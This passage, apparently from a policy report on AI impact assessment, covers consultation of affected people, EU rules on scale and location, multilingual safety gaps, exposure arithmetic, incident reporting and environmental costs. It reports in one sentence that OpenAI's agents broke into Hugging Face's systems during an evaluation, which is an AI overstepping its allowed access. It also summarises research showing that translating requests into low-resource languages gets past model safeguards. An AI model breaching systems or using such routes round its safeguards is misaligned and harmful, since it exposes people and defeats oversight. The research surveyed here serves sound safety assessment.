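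Affected people can also spot failures that testers wouldn't think to look for. In FRA's discussions, a parent in Sweden whose family came from a region with many dialects doubted that an AI could tell whether a child was reading them correctly. Testers could turn that concern into a test the same week, using recordings of children from the region. A participant in Spain wanted the official notice of a decision to include a link to appeal, which would be easy to add and would make errors easier to undo.

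The same study describes a change like this, though a deployer, not the families, asked for it. The deployer realised that a reading test might underrate children who spoke another language at home, because they wouldn't know certain words or references. It got the supplier to adjust the texts and let schools register these pupils separately. A supplier can grant such a request much more easily before the contract is signed and the tool is in classrooms.

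Consultation has limits as evidence. FRA spoke to 18 members of the public and says their views aren't representative. A dozen volunteers can't estimate an error rate, and those with time for an evening meeting may not be the people the system hurts most. Volunteers mainly help by suggesting what to measure and how much a given error would matter.

Consulting the people affected becomes a formality when the organisation has already decided. Typical signs are a signed contract, a presentation with no error rates, and questions only about the wording of a leaflet. A reviewer can check by asking for the list of objections and what the organisation did about each one. If every objection was merely "noted", the meeting should not count as a safeguard.

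Amsterdam took Smart Check to its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients. The council objected, but the city went ahead with a live trial and ended the project because of the trial's error rates. The council's basic question was whether the city should score welfare applicants for suspicion at all, and measuring error rates could not settle that question.

European law largely leaves deployers to decide whether to consult the people affected. A recital to the AI Act encourages them to involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society, but Article 27 does not require it. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked the European Commission for "meaningful public consultation" on the questionnaire. Anyone can now comment on the draft online. For the practical trials, the Commission invited deployers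 to try the form on their own systems but did not invite the people those systems assess.

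## Places, scale and records of use

The claim-ranking tool from earlier examples could be fairly safe in one city and do real damage in another, even with the same code and the same number of mistakes. Mistakes do more harm where appeals are slow and claimants can't get free legal advice. Reviewers therefore ask where a system will run, who there can correct its mistakes, and how well local institutions cope with them.

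Local language and custom can also change how many mistakes a tool makes. A tool trained on data from cities where most households are couples with children may treat several claims from one address as a sign of fraud. In a town where grandparents, parents and married children often share a house, it would keep flagging honest families.

Location also determines which law applies. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, covers foreign services that have a substantial connection to the EU. Under one of its recitals, advertising in the local language or appearing in a national app store can show that a company is targeting a country, but having a website that people there can open is not enough. The location of the computers matters too, mainly for data protection and carbon emissions.

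### How EU rules ask about location

EU data protection law treats geography as part of scale. Estonia's list of cases that need an impact assessment, hosted by the European Data Protection Board, gives four factors for judging whether processing is "large scale": the number of people, the volume and range of data, the duration, and the geographical extent. The number of people can be measured as a share of the relevant population. A tool that covers only 3,000 people may still cover every benefit claimant in a rural district.

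The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its own assessment template for public consultation in March 2026. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment Explainer* (2026) asks for the "geographical and organisational reach" of the processing and how often each person encounters it. It also asks about cross-border processing, which a company can carry out without a foreign office. A hiring tool run only from Lisbon counts if it substantially affects applicants in both Portugal and Spain.

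Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks every year, and before they launch functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks, according to FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022). The assessment must consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects, including when specific to a Member State", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

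On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The duties start in January 2027 and cover ChatGPT's search function, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). A recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the DSA assessment the first point of entry for examining AI systems inside such services, so Article 34 of the DSA may become the main legal source of questions about language for some widely used chatbots.

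A duty to consider regions doesn't guarantee a useful comparison of them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first DSA risk report from the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, for not examining how prominent each risk was in different Member States and for covering only risks that had already materialised.

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must list in an EU database every Member State where they have placed the system on the market, put it into service or made it available, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. The list shows where a system is offered but not how much people use it. For a tool with one customer in Malta and 500 in Germany, it would contain only the names of the two countries.

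The public can't see every entry. The European Commission's *Article 49* puts police, migration and border-control systems in a restricted section and leaves critical infrastructure to national registers. The 2026 amendments removed the list of countries from entries for Annex III systems that the provider has judged not to be high-risk. Outsiders can still learn that such a system exists and which legal condition the provider relied on to exempt it, but they may not be able to tell from the entry where to look for people it may have harmed.

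### Safety in different languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English, so a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Swahili. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe requests into languages with little digital text. Translation raised the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The paper also cites a 2024 finding by Deng and colleagues that such languages were about three times as likely to elicit harmful content even when users weren't trying to defeat the safeguards.

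A newer test found a much smaller gap, though on a different model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the same 75 prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other five languages, it gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts, or 9.3%. The rate ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

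These figures are fairly rough. Zero failures in 75 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%, so English may be less safe than it looks. A translation program produced the non-English prompts, and a small AI model judged the answers. In one group of Yoruba prompts, the unsafe rate of 24% is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker checked. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so the test can't show how large the gap is in the best current models.

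*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests why the gap exists. The researchers examined several models for the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10% of the signal found in English. The models represented literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the prompts almost identically, so they seem to have encoded the meaning without connecting it to refusal. This evidence is indirect, because a weak internal signal doesn't show how often a model would give a harmful answer.

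Mistakes also happen in the other direction. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages, which together have more than 1.2 billion speakers. Some models refused harmless requests in less common scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe text. The safety verdict was the same in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Full agreement is a demanding standard, since even if each language independently produced the usual verdict 84% of the time, all 12 would agree on only about 12% of prompts. Still, an English test result would be a poor guide to what a Bengali or Tamil speaker can expect.

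Developers can narrow the gap with methods such as Soteria, which cut Llama 3.1's unsafe rate in Bulgarian from 17% to 8%, according to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026). They can also add separate filters that check prompts and answers, such as Qwen3Guard, which reportedly covers 119 languages. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that the multilingual data behind such filters relies heavily on machine translations of English safety data. Translated data may lack the slurs and scams that people in a particular country encounter. A supplier that advertises a long list of languages should be able to give error rates for those its customers speak, with native speakers checking at least a sample.

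Accuracy also varies by language, as the exam-question results in the section on training data showed, so some users may get both worse answers and weaker safeguards.

### Calculating exposure

Suppose people use an AI service ten million times a day, and one use in a million ends in a harmful failure. The service then causes ten such failures a day. Now suppose 2% of the uses are in a language where failure is ten times as common.

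| | Uses a day | Failures per million uses | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages | 9.8 million | 1 | 9.8 |
| Weaker language | 0.2 million | 10 | 2.0 |
| Total | 10 million | 1.18 | 11.8 |

The total rises by only 18%, and a developer watching it might not notice. But speakers of the weaker language bear 2.0 of the 11.8 failures, or about 17%, with 2% of the use. The same calculation works for any number of uses *N*, ordinary failure rate *r*, share of use *s* and multiple *k*:

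failures = *N* × *r* × (1 + *s*(*k* − 1))

The number of failures also depends on how use is split between languages. If an advertising campaign raises the weaker language's share to 10% of use while the daily total stays the same, failures rise to 19 a day, and more than half of them affect that language's speakers. This happens even though the model and its failure rate in each language have not changed.

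Ten million uses in a day could come from ten million people who try the service once or from a million who use it ten times every day. For someone in the second group, the chance of at least one harmful failure in a year is about 0.4% in most languages and 3.6% in the weaker one. A reviewer needs the number of uses to estimate total harm and the number of people to estimate the risk to each person.

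### How the form of release changes exposure

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it as a hosted service that runs on computers the developer controls, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

| | Internal use | Hosted service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Staff and invited testers | Customers the developer accepts | Anyone with suitable hardware |
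| Limits by country | Easy to set | Partial, since users can disguise their location | Unenforceable once copies spread |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Usually quick | Impossible for existing copies |
| Records of use | As complete as the developer chooses | Logs, within privacy limits | None from private copies |

Internal use keeps the number of users small, but it doesn't confine the harm to the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation. An assessment that lists exposure as "staff only" should also state what the model can reach over the internet.

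The difference between the other two forms is clearest after something goes wrong. Suppose a fault in the example service causes all 11.8 failures a day, and the developer finds it after 30 days, when about 354 failures have happened. If the service is hosted, the developer can stop the failures by repairing it or switching it off. If people run their own copies and a third of the use stays on the old version, about four failures a day continue, or more than 1,400 over the next year, and the developer may never hear of them.

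EU law takes some account of how a system is released. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If users get around a provider's safeguards, the provider should take reasonable corrective measures. A recital to the 2026 amendments says that what is reasonable depends partly on the release strategy, including open-source release. For services the provider still controls, such as a website, the measures could include tracking and reporting cases of misuse. Article 2(12) also exempts free and open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on prohibited practices or transparency, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

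Publishing weights also has safety benefits. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records abroad, and outsiders can fix weaknesses that the developer has no commercial reason to fix. Because Llama 3.1 is downloadable, researchers who cared about Bulgarian could work on the model themselves. But when assessing exposure, a reviewer should treat publishing the weights as a permanent, worldwide release, even if the developer plans to "launch in two countries first".

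### What records of use can show

Once a system is running, records can replace the guesses in an exposure calculation. Ziosi and colleagues divide them into data on where organisations have deployed a model, data on how people use particular applications, and reports of incidents and wider effects. Deployment data should ideally break use down by sector, country and type of application, but researchers often have to piece it together from surveys, public registers and whatever companies volunteer.

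Suppose the developer in the example checks three million randomly chosen uses and finds nine harmful failures. The observed rate is three per million, and the true rate plausibly lies between 1.4 and 5.7 per million. The original estimate of one per million was too low, and the service probably causes about 30 harmful failures a day.

The sample is much less informative about the weaker language. It contains only about 60,000 uses in that language, so even at ten failures per million the developer would expect 0.6 failures and have a better than even chance of seeing none. To measure the rate there, the developer has to take extra samples from that language. Checking millions of conversations also requires an automatic filter, which may work badly in that language, and someone has to decide how much private text the company may read.

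Outsiders get far less information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that use after release and its effects were among the topics they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but most companies scored in both years also did worse. OpenAI fell 14 points and Meta fell 29.

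Anthropic and OpenAI have released high-level, anonymised statistics on use, though Ziosi and colleagues find disclosure limited overall. OpenAI also has to report its EU audience under the DSA. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT search averaged about 159.1 million monthly users there in the six months to 31 March 2026, against a threshold of 45 million. OpenAI calculated this figure only to comply with the DSA, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that search users are only part of the total.

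The figure is good enough for its legal purpose, which is to establish that the service is very large, but reviewers can't use it to fill in the exposure table. A total for 27 countries doesn't show how many people write in Latvian, and a monthly user might search once or 500 times. A breakdown by country would help only partly, since Latvia has many Russian speakers. Reviewers should ask the developer for the number of uses by language and by country, in absolute numbers.

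### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect cases in which AI systems have caused harm. Ziosi and colleagues compare them with incident repositories in aviation and cybersecurity. Participation in the AI databases is voluntary, and they don't work together well.

A count of incidents doesn't give a failure rate without the number of uses. If one chatbot has 40 recorded incidents in 100 million uses and another has ten in one million, the first has more incidents, but the second has 25 times the rate of recorded incidents, at 10 per million uses compared with 0.4.

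Harms that attract attention are also more likely to be reported. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will make the news, whereas a seasonal worker who gets wrong advice about a benefit deadline may not realise that software was involved. Suppose that one in ten failures in the other languages of the exposure example reaches a database, but only one in 100 in the weaker language does, because few journalists cover that language. Over a year, about 3,580 failures in the other languages produce 358 reports, and 730 failures in the weaker language produce seven. The weaker language would then account for about 2% of reports, the same as its share of use. A reviewer would see no sign of a problem in the reports, even though speakers of that language suffer 17% of the failures.

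Incident records help identify risks. One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened, so a reviewer can look for the same conditions elsewhere. But the records shouldn't determine the likelihood score unless someone has also counted the uses and estimated how many incidents go unreported.

### Monitoring and reporting duties in the EU

Mandatory reporting should reduce the bias towards newsworthy cases. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the Member State where the incident occurred. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

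The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a critical-infrastructure disruption. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if a full one follows. It must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

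Because reports go to the country where the harm happened, a hosted system that fails in 12 countries could produce 12 separate files. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, so the Commission has a chance to see the pattern. But Article 73 doesn't require providers to report the number of uses, so regulators will need that number from another source to calculate an incident rate. Many smaller harms will also fall below the reporting threshold, so a week's delay in a benefit payment might never appear, even if it happens to thousands of people.

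The duty has had little practical effect so far. Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but the high-risk rules it depends on don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Providers of high-risk systems will also have to keep a plan for monitoring them after release. According to Steptoe, the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for these plans and must instead publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. The change gives providers more freedom but could make their records harder to compare.

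Article 55(1)(c) separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, as Latham & Watkins explain. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents covers only high-risk systems. Freshfields note that the Commission tries to align it with the OECD's reporting framework where possible. A common format would let researchers combine cases from different countries.

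## Environmental costs

Reviewers who know how many requests a system handles can also estimate its environmental impact. They count electricity and water use, carbon emissions, the manufacture and disposal of hardware, and effects on the areas around data centres. Some of this impact comes from training the model, and each request adds more.

| Cost | Usual measure | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|
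| Electricity | Watt-hours per request; megawatt-hours for training | Model size, length of the task, cooling |
| Carbon emissions | Grams or tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, which includes other greenhouse gases | Source of the electricity |
| Water | Litres evaporated | Cooling method, climate, type of power plant |
| Hardware | Emissions from manufacture; metals used up | Number of chips and how long they last |
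| Local effects | No common measure | Spare grid capacity, water supply, land |

Using a litre of water matters more in a dry region, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted. European data centres cluster around Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and the trade publication Enlit reports concern about grids and land in those areas. More computing for AI could also increase tension over water rights and rare earth minerals, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sustainability risks and allocative harms*.

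### What current rules require

Under Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, providers of general-purpose models must document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption". If they don't know it, they can estimate it from the computing resources they used.

The documentation form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has two energy items. For training, providers enter megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures. For use, they enter the number of arithmetic operations in a benchmark task of their choice, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The form doesn't require watt-hours for use because these also depend on the hardware and how the operator runs the model. Under the Code, only the EU's AI Office and national authorities can see the answers, and only on request, so a city that buys a product based on the model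 has no right to them.

Providers may also write "N/A" for training energy if a hardware or computing supplier hasn't given them critical information. A Member of the European Parliament complained that the Act contains no such exemption, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* explains. The Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*, 2026). The inquiry was still open in May, when The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* appeared.

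The complaint seems reasonable, because the same form requires the number of operations used in training, which is enough for a rough energy estimate. Suppose a developer used 10²⁵ operations on chips that perform 5 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule. Training would have taken 2 × 10¹³ joules, or about 5,600 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it is far more useful than "N/A".

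Measurements of AI's energy use may improve. The European Commission has consulted on measurement methods and on a possible energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

In Canada's questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat includes the "ongoing sustainability of an environmental ecosystem" among the impacts departments must assess, but the question concerns the effects of the decision, not of the computing used to make it. Software that approves logging permits, for example, could greatly damage a forest even if it used little computing power.

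An older completed form, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a tool that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits. The department answered "Little to no impact", which added one point to the score, but its explanation, that the tool would let officers focus on claims that need attention, has nothing to do with ecosystems. The answer is probably still correct, since the tool uses a random forest, a fairly simple kind of model that needs little computing.

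### From requests to tonnes of carbon

The basic calculation multiplies four numbers:

emissions = energy per request × number of requests × data-centre overhead × carbon intensity of the grid

Overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. A ratio of 1.1 means cooling, power conversion and other building services add 10%. Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour.

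A chatbot that uses 0.3 watt-hours per request, including overhead such as cooling, and handles 100 million requests a day would use 30 megawatt-hours a day, an average draw of 1.25 megawatts. That would produce 12 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, or 1.5 tonnes on a cleaner grid that emits 0.05 kg. The 0.3 watt-hours already include overhead, so multiplying by an overhead factor such as 1.1 would count it twice.

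Reviewers also have to choose between two versions of carbon intensity. A location-based figure uses the mix of power plants on the local grid. A market-based figure gives the company credit for clean electricity it has bought, even if that electricity is generated far away or mostly at other times. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's location-based figure for 2024 was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour and its market-based figure was 94. The example chatbot would emit 10.4 tonnes a day by the first figure and 2.8 by the second. Reviewers need the location-based figure when choosing a site and both figures when comparing suppliers.

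Neither average works well for a data centre that generates its own power. The climate software company Watershed estimates in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) that about 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is meant to do this, and that nearly three-quarters of the power generated this way would come from natural gas.

### What the published figures include

Google and the French company Mistral published detailed studies within a month of each other in 2025. Their figures for the environmental impact of a single answer appear to differ widely.

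| | Google: median text prompt | Mistral: 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | Not published |
| Carbon | 0.03 g | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL |
| Carbon accounting | Market-based | Location-based |
| Making the hardware | Emissions included | Included |
| Training | Excluded | In a separate total |

Elsworth and colleagues measured the energy Google's servers used to answer real users' prompts in May 2025. Of the 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, AI chips used 0.14, the processors and memory around them 0.06, idle machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02, and building overhead 0.02. When the researchers counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 watt-hours. A supplier could publish either 0.24 or 0.10 as its "energy per prompt".

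Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) covers the full life cycle of its Large 2 model, including server manufacturing. Part of the gap between Mistral's and Google's carbon figures comes from accounting. Google's location-based grid figure would put its median prompt at about 0.09 grams and shrink the gap from 38 times to about 12. The rest could come from larger models, longer answers, dirtier grids or a fuller count of hardware. Mistral's energy figure would help separate these causes.

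The example chatbot would use 26 cubic metres of water a day based on Google's figure and 4,500 based on Mistral's. Google counts only water that its data centres consume, mainly for cooling, whereas Mistral's method includes significant upstream impacts. Neither average shows how much of the water comes from the local supply, which a town would need to know when deciding whether to host a data centre.

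Mistral also measured the depletion of scarce materials, converting each one to an equivalent weight of antimony. Large 2's total was 660 kg, equivalent to extracting about 280 kg of gold. Mistral approximated the impact of making the chips because no reliable inventory exists. Neither company gives a separate figure for disposal.

Figures like these go out of date quickly. Google reports that the energy use of its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so even a careful estimate from 2023 can be far too high for a present-day chatbot.

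*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) compared 134 published estimates by what they include. Estimates for a short chat answer differed by a factor of 100, but five independent estimates for ordinary answers from ChatGPT, Gemini or similar large-scale services ranged only from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours. The 0.3 in the example above is therefore a fairly safe assumption for short text answers.

### Long reasoning and agent tasks

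It is a poor assumption for other work. The table gives Bahi's central values and ranges, with emissions calculated for a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour.

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | CO₂ (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 0.14 |
| Chat over a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 1.2 |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 1.9 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 50 |
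| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 60 |

A reasoning model writes a long chain of reasoning, much of it hidden from the user, and each token takes energy. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues modelled this effect in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*. Mytton reports in *Energy use of AI inference* that raising the typical output from 300 tokens to 5,000 increased the median energy use from 0.31 to 3.91 watt-hours.

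Other estimates are much higher. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites 33.8 watt-hours for a long prompt to GPT-5 on a high reasoning setting. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) attributes more than 14 grams of carbon dioxide to each query to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. These estimates come from models of commercial services built from public data, not from meter readings. *How Hungry is AI?* also supplies nine of the ten estimates behind Bahi's figure for reasoning. Oviedo and colleagues found that estimates which ignore the efficiencies of large-scale operation can be 4 to 20 times too high. Reasoning clearly uses several times more energy than a short answer, but the multiple is still uncertain.

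Agents use even more energy because one instruction sets off many calls to the model, and at each step the model processes the growing record of its earlier work. *Networking-Aware Energy Efficiency in Agentic AI Inference* (2026) points out that agents working together may also repeat one another's work.

In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated how much energy his own use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took over eight weeks. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of those tokens were cache reads, in which the model reuses stored calculations from text it has already processed, and about 0.4% were output. Hausfather assumed that a cache read takes 10% of the energy of fresh input and estimated a total of 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours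 per prompt. When he varied that assumption and the method, his totals ranged from 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours.

Hausfather's use was unusually heavy. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, applied a similar method to his own records and got about 41 watt-hours for a median session, compared with Hausfather's 600. Bahi's value for an agent task comes from Hausfather alone, so a deployer should count tokens in its own trial before relying on that value. The energy per token would still be a guess, because no provider discloses how much energy a cache read uses.

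The energy use of a median prompt gives almost no information about this kind of use. To find the median, Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. Prompts to the models ranked above it could use ten times more energy without changing the result. Google chose the median because a few heavy prompts would make an average unrepresentative of a typical user. The median is suitable for estimating the energy use of one ordinary prompt, but calculating total energy use requires the average.

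If 1% of the example chatbot's 100 million daily requests became agent tasks at 150 watt-hours each, the median request would still use 0.3 watt-hours. Total daily use would rise from 30 megawatt-hours to about 180, with agent tasks accounting for 83% of it, and daily emissions on the dirtier grid would rise from 12 tonnes to 72.

### Training's share

Training emissions occur once, so each request's share depends on how many requests the model eventually serves. Suppose training emitted 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 100 million requests a day, that comes to 1 gram per request after 100 days and 0.1 grams after 1,000 days, slightly less than the 0.12 grams from using the model on the dirtier grid.

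Developers seldom publish either number. In an example from *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a company spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model, and training makes up between 32% and 56% of its footprint, depending on how much use the model is assumed to get over its lifetime. Mistral's main total, 20,400 tonnes, covers training plus 18 months of use, and the software developer Willison (2026) criticises the company for not separating the two. The total equals the emissions of about 18 billion of Mistral's 400-token answers.

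It is simplest to report emissions from training on a separate line, because whether to count them depends on who is deciding. A developer deciding whether to train a model should certainly count them in full. A deployer choosing among finished models has some reason to leave them out, since its choice can't undo past emissions, but its payments help fund the next model.

### How the cost enters the verdict

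Environmental harm is hard to score by likelihood and severity because some of it is certain, each request adds only a tiny amount, and most of the people who bear it never use the system. A farmer whose well runs low has no decision to appeal against, unlike a benefit claimant who is wrongly refused. Including this harm in a single risk score would hide who bears it, so reviewers usually do better to list it separately, in kilowatt-hours, tonnes and litres, with the location.

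Environmental cost rarely decides whether a project goes ahead, because almost any useful task is worth more than the damage its emissions do. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, a short answer on the dirtier grid does about 0.002 cents of damage and an agent task does about 1.2 cents.

Environmental impact has more influence on how an organisation builds and runs a system than on whether it uses one. Suppose the city's tool ranks 1,000 housing-benefit claims a week. A small text classifier, at Bahi's figure of 0.0023 watt-hours per claim, would use about 0.12 kilowatt-hours a year. An agent using 150 watt-hours per claim would use 7,800 kilowatt-hours a year and emit about 3 tonnes. Those emissions wouldn't justify rejecting a tool that spares dozens of families a wrongful refusal, but they would be a good reason to ask why the city needs an agent to rank claims.

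Model size is often the easiest thing to change. Mistral finds that impacts are roughly proportional to it, and suggests that public buyers include size and efficiency in their procurement criteria. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts the energy use of reasoning models at up to 30 times that of smaller variants, and finds that carbon intensity differs more than fivefold between US grid regions. An office can also run a system less often, for instance by ranking claims weekly instead of after every new document. But saving 2 tonnes of carbon a year does not justify using a smaller model that wrongly refuses ten more people in that time.

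Environmental impact can still be a reason to stop a project that offers little benefit but runs at enormous volume, such as automatically generating a video for every search. It also matters more in deciding whether to build a data centre in a dry region, because the building will use local water and power for years, whichever models run in it.

### Indirect savings and rebound

AI can also change emissions elsewhere, and these changes may be much larger than its own footprint. Suppose a delivery company emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fuel and buys route-planning software that cuts fuel use by 10%. This saves 100 tonnes a year, while the software might emit one. An assessment that counted only the software's own emissions would find a small environmental harm and miss the much larger saving.

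But cheaper deliveries attract more orders. If the vans travel 4% further as a result, emissions rise from 900 tonnes to 936, and the saving falls to 64. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to cancel the whole saving. Hausfather sees the paradox in AI computing itself, where energy efficiency has improved about 150-fold since 2016 while total energy use has kept growing. Efficiency didn't necessarily cause all of that growth, since better models would have attracted users anyway.

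The main objection to counting indirect savings is that the evidence is usually poor and often comes from people selling the product. The campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) examined prominent claims about AI's climate benefits and found that most concerned "traditional" AI, which uses far less energy than consumer generative tools, so the savings from a wind-forecasting model don't excuse a chatbot's emissions. Even neutral analysts lack good tools for estimating the wider effects. Koomey (2026), in *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*, notes that current economic models don't represent the effects of technological change in enough detail.

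Assessments that count the environmental benefits of using AI should also count the harm it causes. Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on Mistral's study, wants AI companies to include the uses they make possible, some of which cause large emissions. Software that finds a new oil field, for example, has a large indirect effect.

Reviewers can deal with this by listing the direct footprint and the indirect effects separately, and counting only savings measured against a baseline. The delivery company could measure its savings fairly easily by comparing fuel bills and distances driven at depots with and without the software. A claim that a general-purpose chatbot will "accelerate the energy transition" should not count as a saving until someone can say how and by how much.

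### One system or the whole industry

Footprints that look negligible for each system can add up to a very large total. Bahi calculates that a billion chat messages a day draw about 14 megawatts. If a billion people each delegated ten agent tasks and asked 20 short questions a day, their use would draw about 63 gigawatts, close to the projected combined average power draw of all the world's data centres in 2026. This scenario is illustrative, but actual demand is also growing fast. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a projection that data centres, which have many uses besides AI, will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 5% in 2025.

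An assessment limited to one system will miss growth in the industry's total energy use, just as comparing each new model only with its rivals will miss a rise in total risk. But a city choosing software for its benefits office cannot control the industry's growth. If assessors held each project responsible for the industry's total, every project would look unacceptable, including those that use almost no energy.

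Industry forecasts have also been badly wrong before. McKibben recalls in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* that in 1999 the US coal industry claimed information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023.

Governments and grid operators are better placed to judge the total, because they can approve power plants, limit water use and decide where data centres go. *Competition issues surrounding the energy and environmental impact of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), from France's Autorité de la concurrence, examines the industry as a whole, including its pressure on electricity, water, rare metals and land. Individual assessments can help by giving annual electricity and water use in absolute amounts, with the location, so that planners can add up the figures.

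That information is hard to get, and developers have been disclosing less about their environmental impact. EU policy keeps the energy and water use of individual data centres confidential, and AlgorithmWatch reports that the Commission copied this provision from an amendment suggested by Microsoft and a lobby group. Residents near a data centre may have to rely on its owner to disclose how much water it uses.

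## Existing safeguards and the risk they leave

Developers and deployers usually answer a list of possible harms with a list of safeguards. For the claim-ranking tool, these might include better training data, software that can't stop payments, a caseworker who checks every flag, and a fast appeal. A reviewer has to decide how much each safeguard lowers the risk.

Reviewers should ask whether a safeguard exists, whether it covers the use under review, how well it works under pressure and who would notice if it failed. The evidence they need depends on where the safeguard acts.

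| Where it acts | Proof that it exists | Coverage to check | Evidence that it works under pressure | Who would notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Filter settings and samples of what the filter removed | Every training stage and language | Tests after retraining on the removed material | Someone who searches the finished dataset for banned items |
| Model | Refusal rates for the exact version on offer | Long conversations as well as single questions | Results from people paid to break it | Staff who repeat the tests after each update |
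| Surrounding system | Logs of blocked requests | Every route to the model, including staff and contractors | Share of attacks stopped, with the rate of false alarms | Someone who regularly sends requests it should block |
| Organisation | Named people with authority to overrule the system | Nights, holidays and staff shortages | Share of planted errors that staff catch on a busy day | A manager who plants the errors |
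| Law and redress | An appeal route with staff and a budget | People who don't know AI was involved | Share of wrong decisions corrected before the damage is permanent | An ombudsman, court or regulator |

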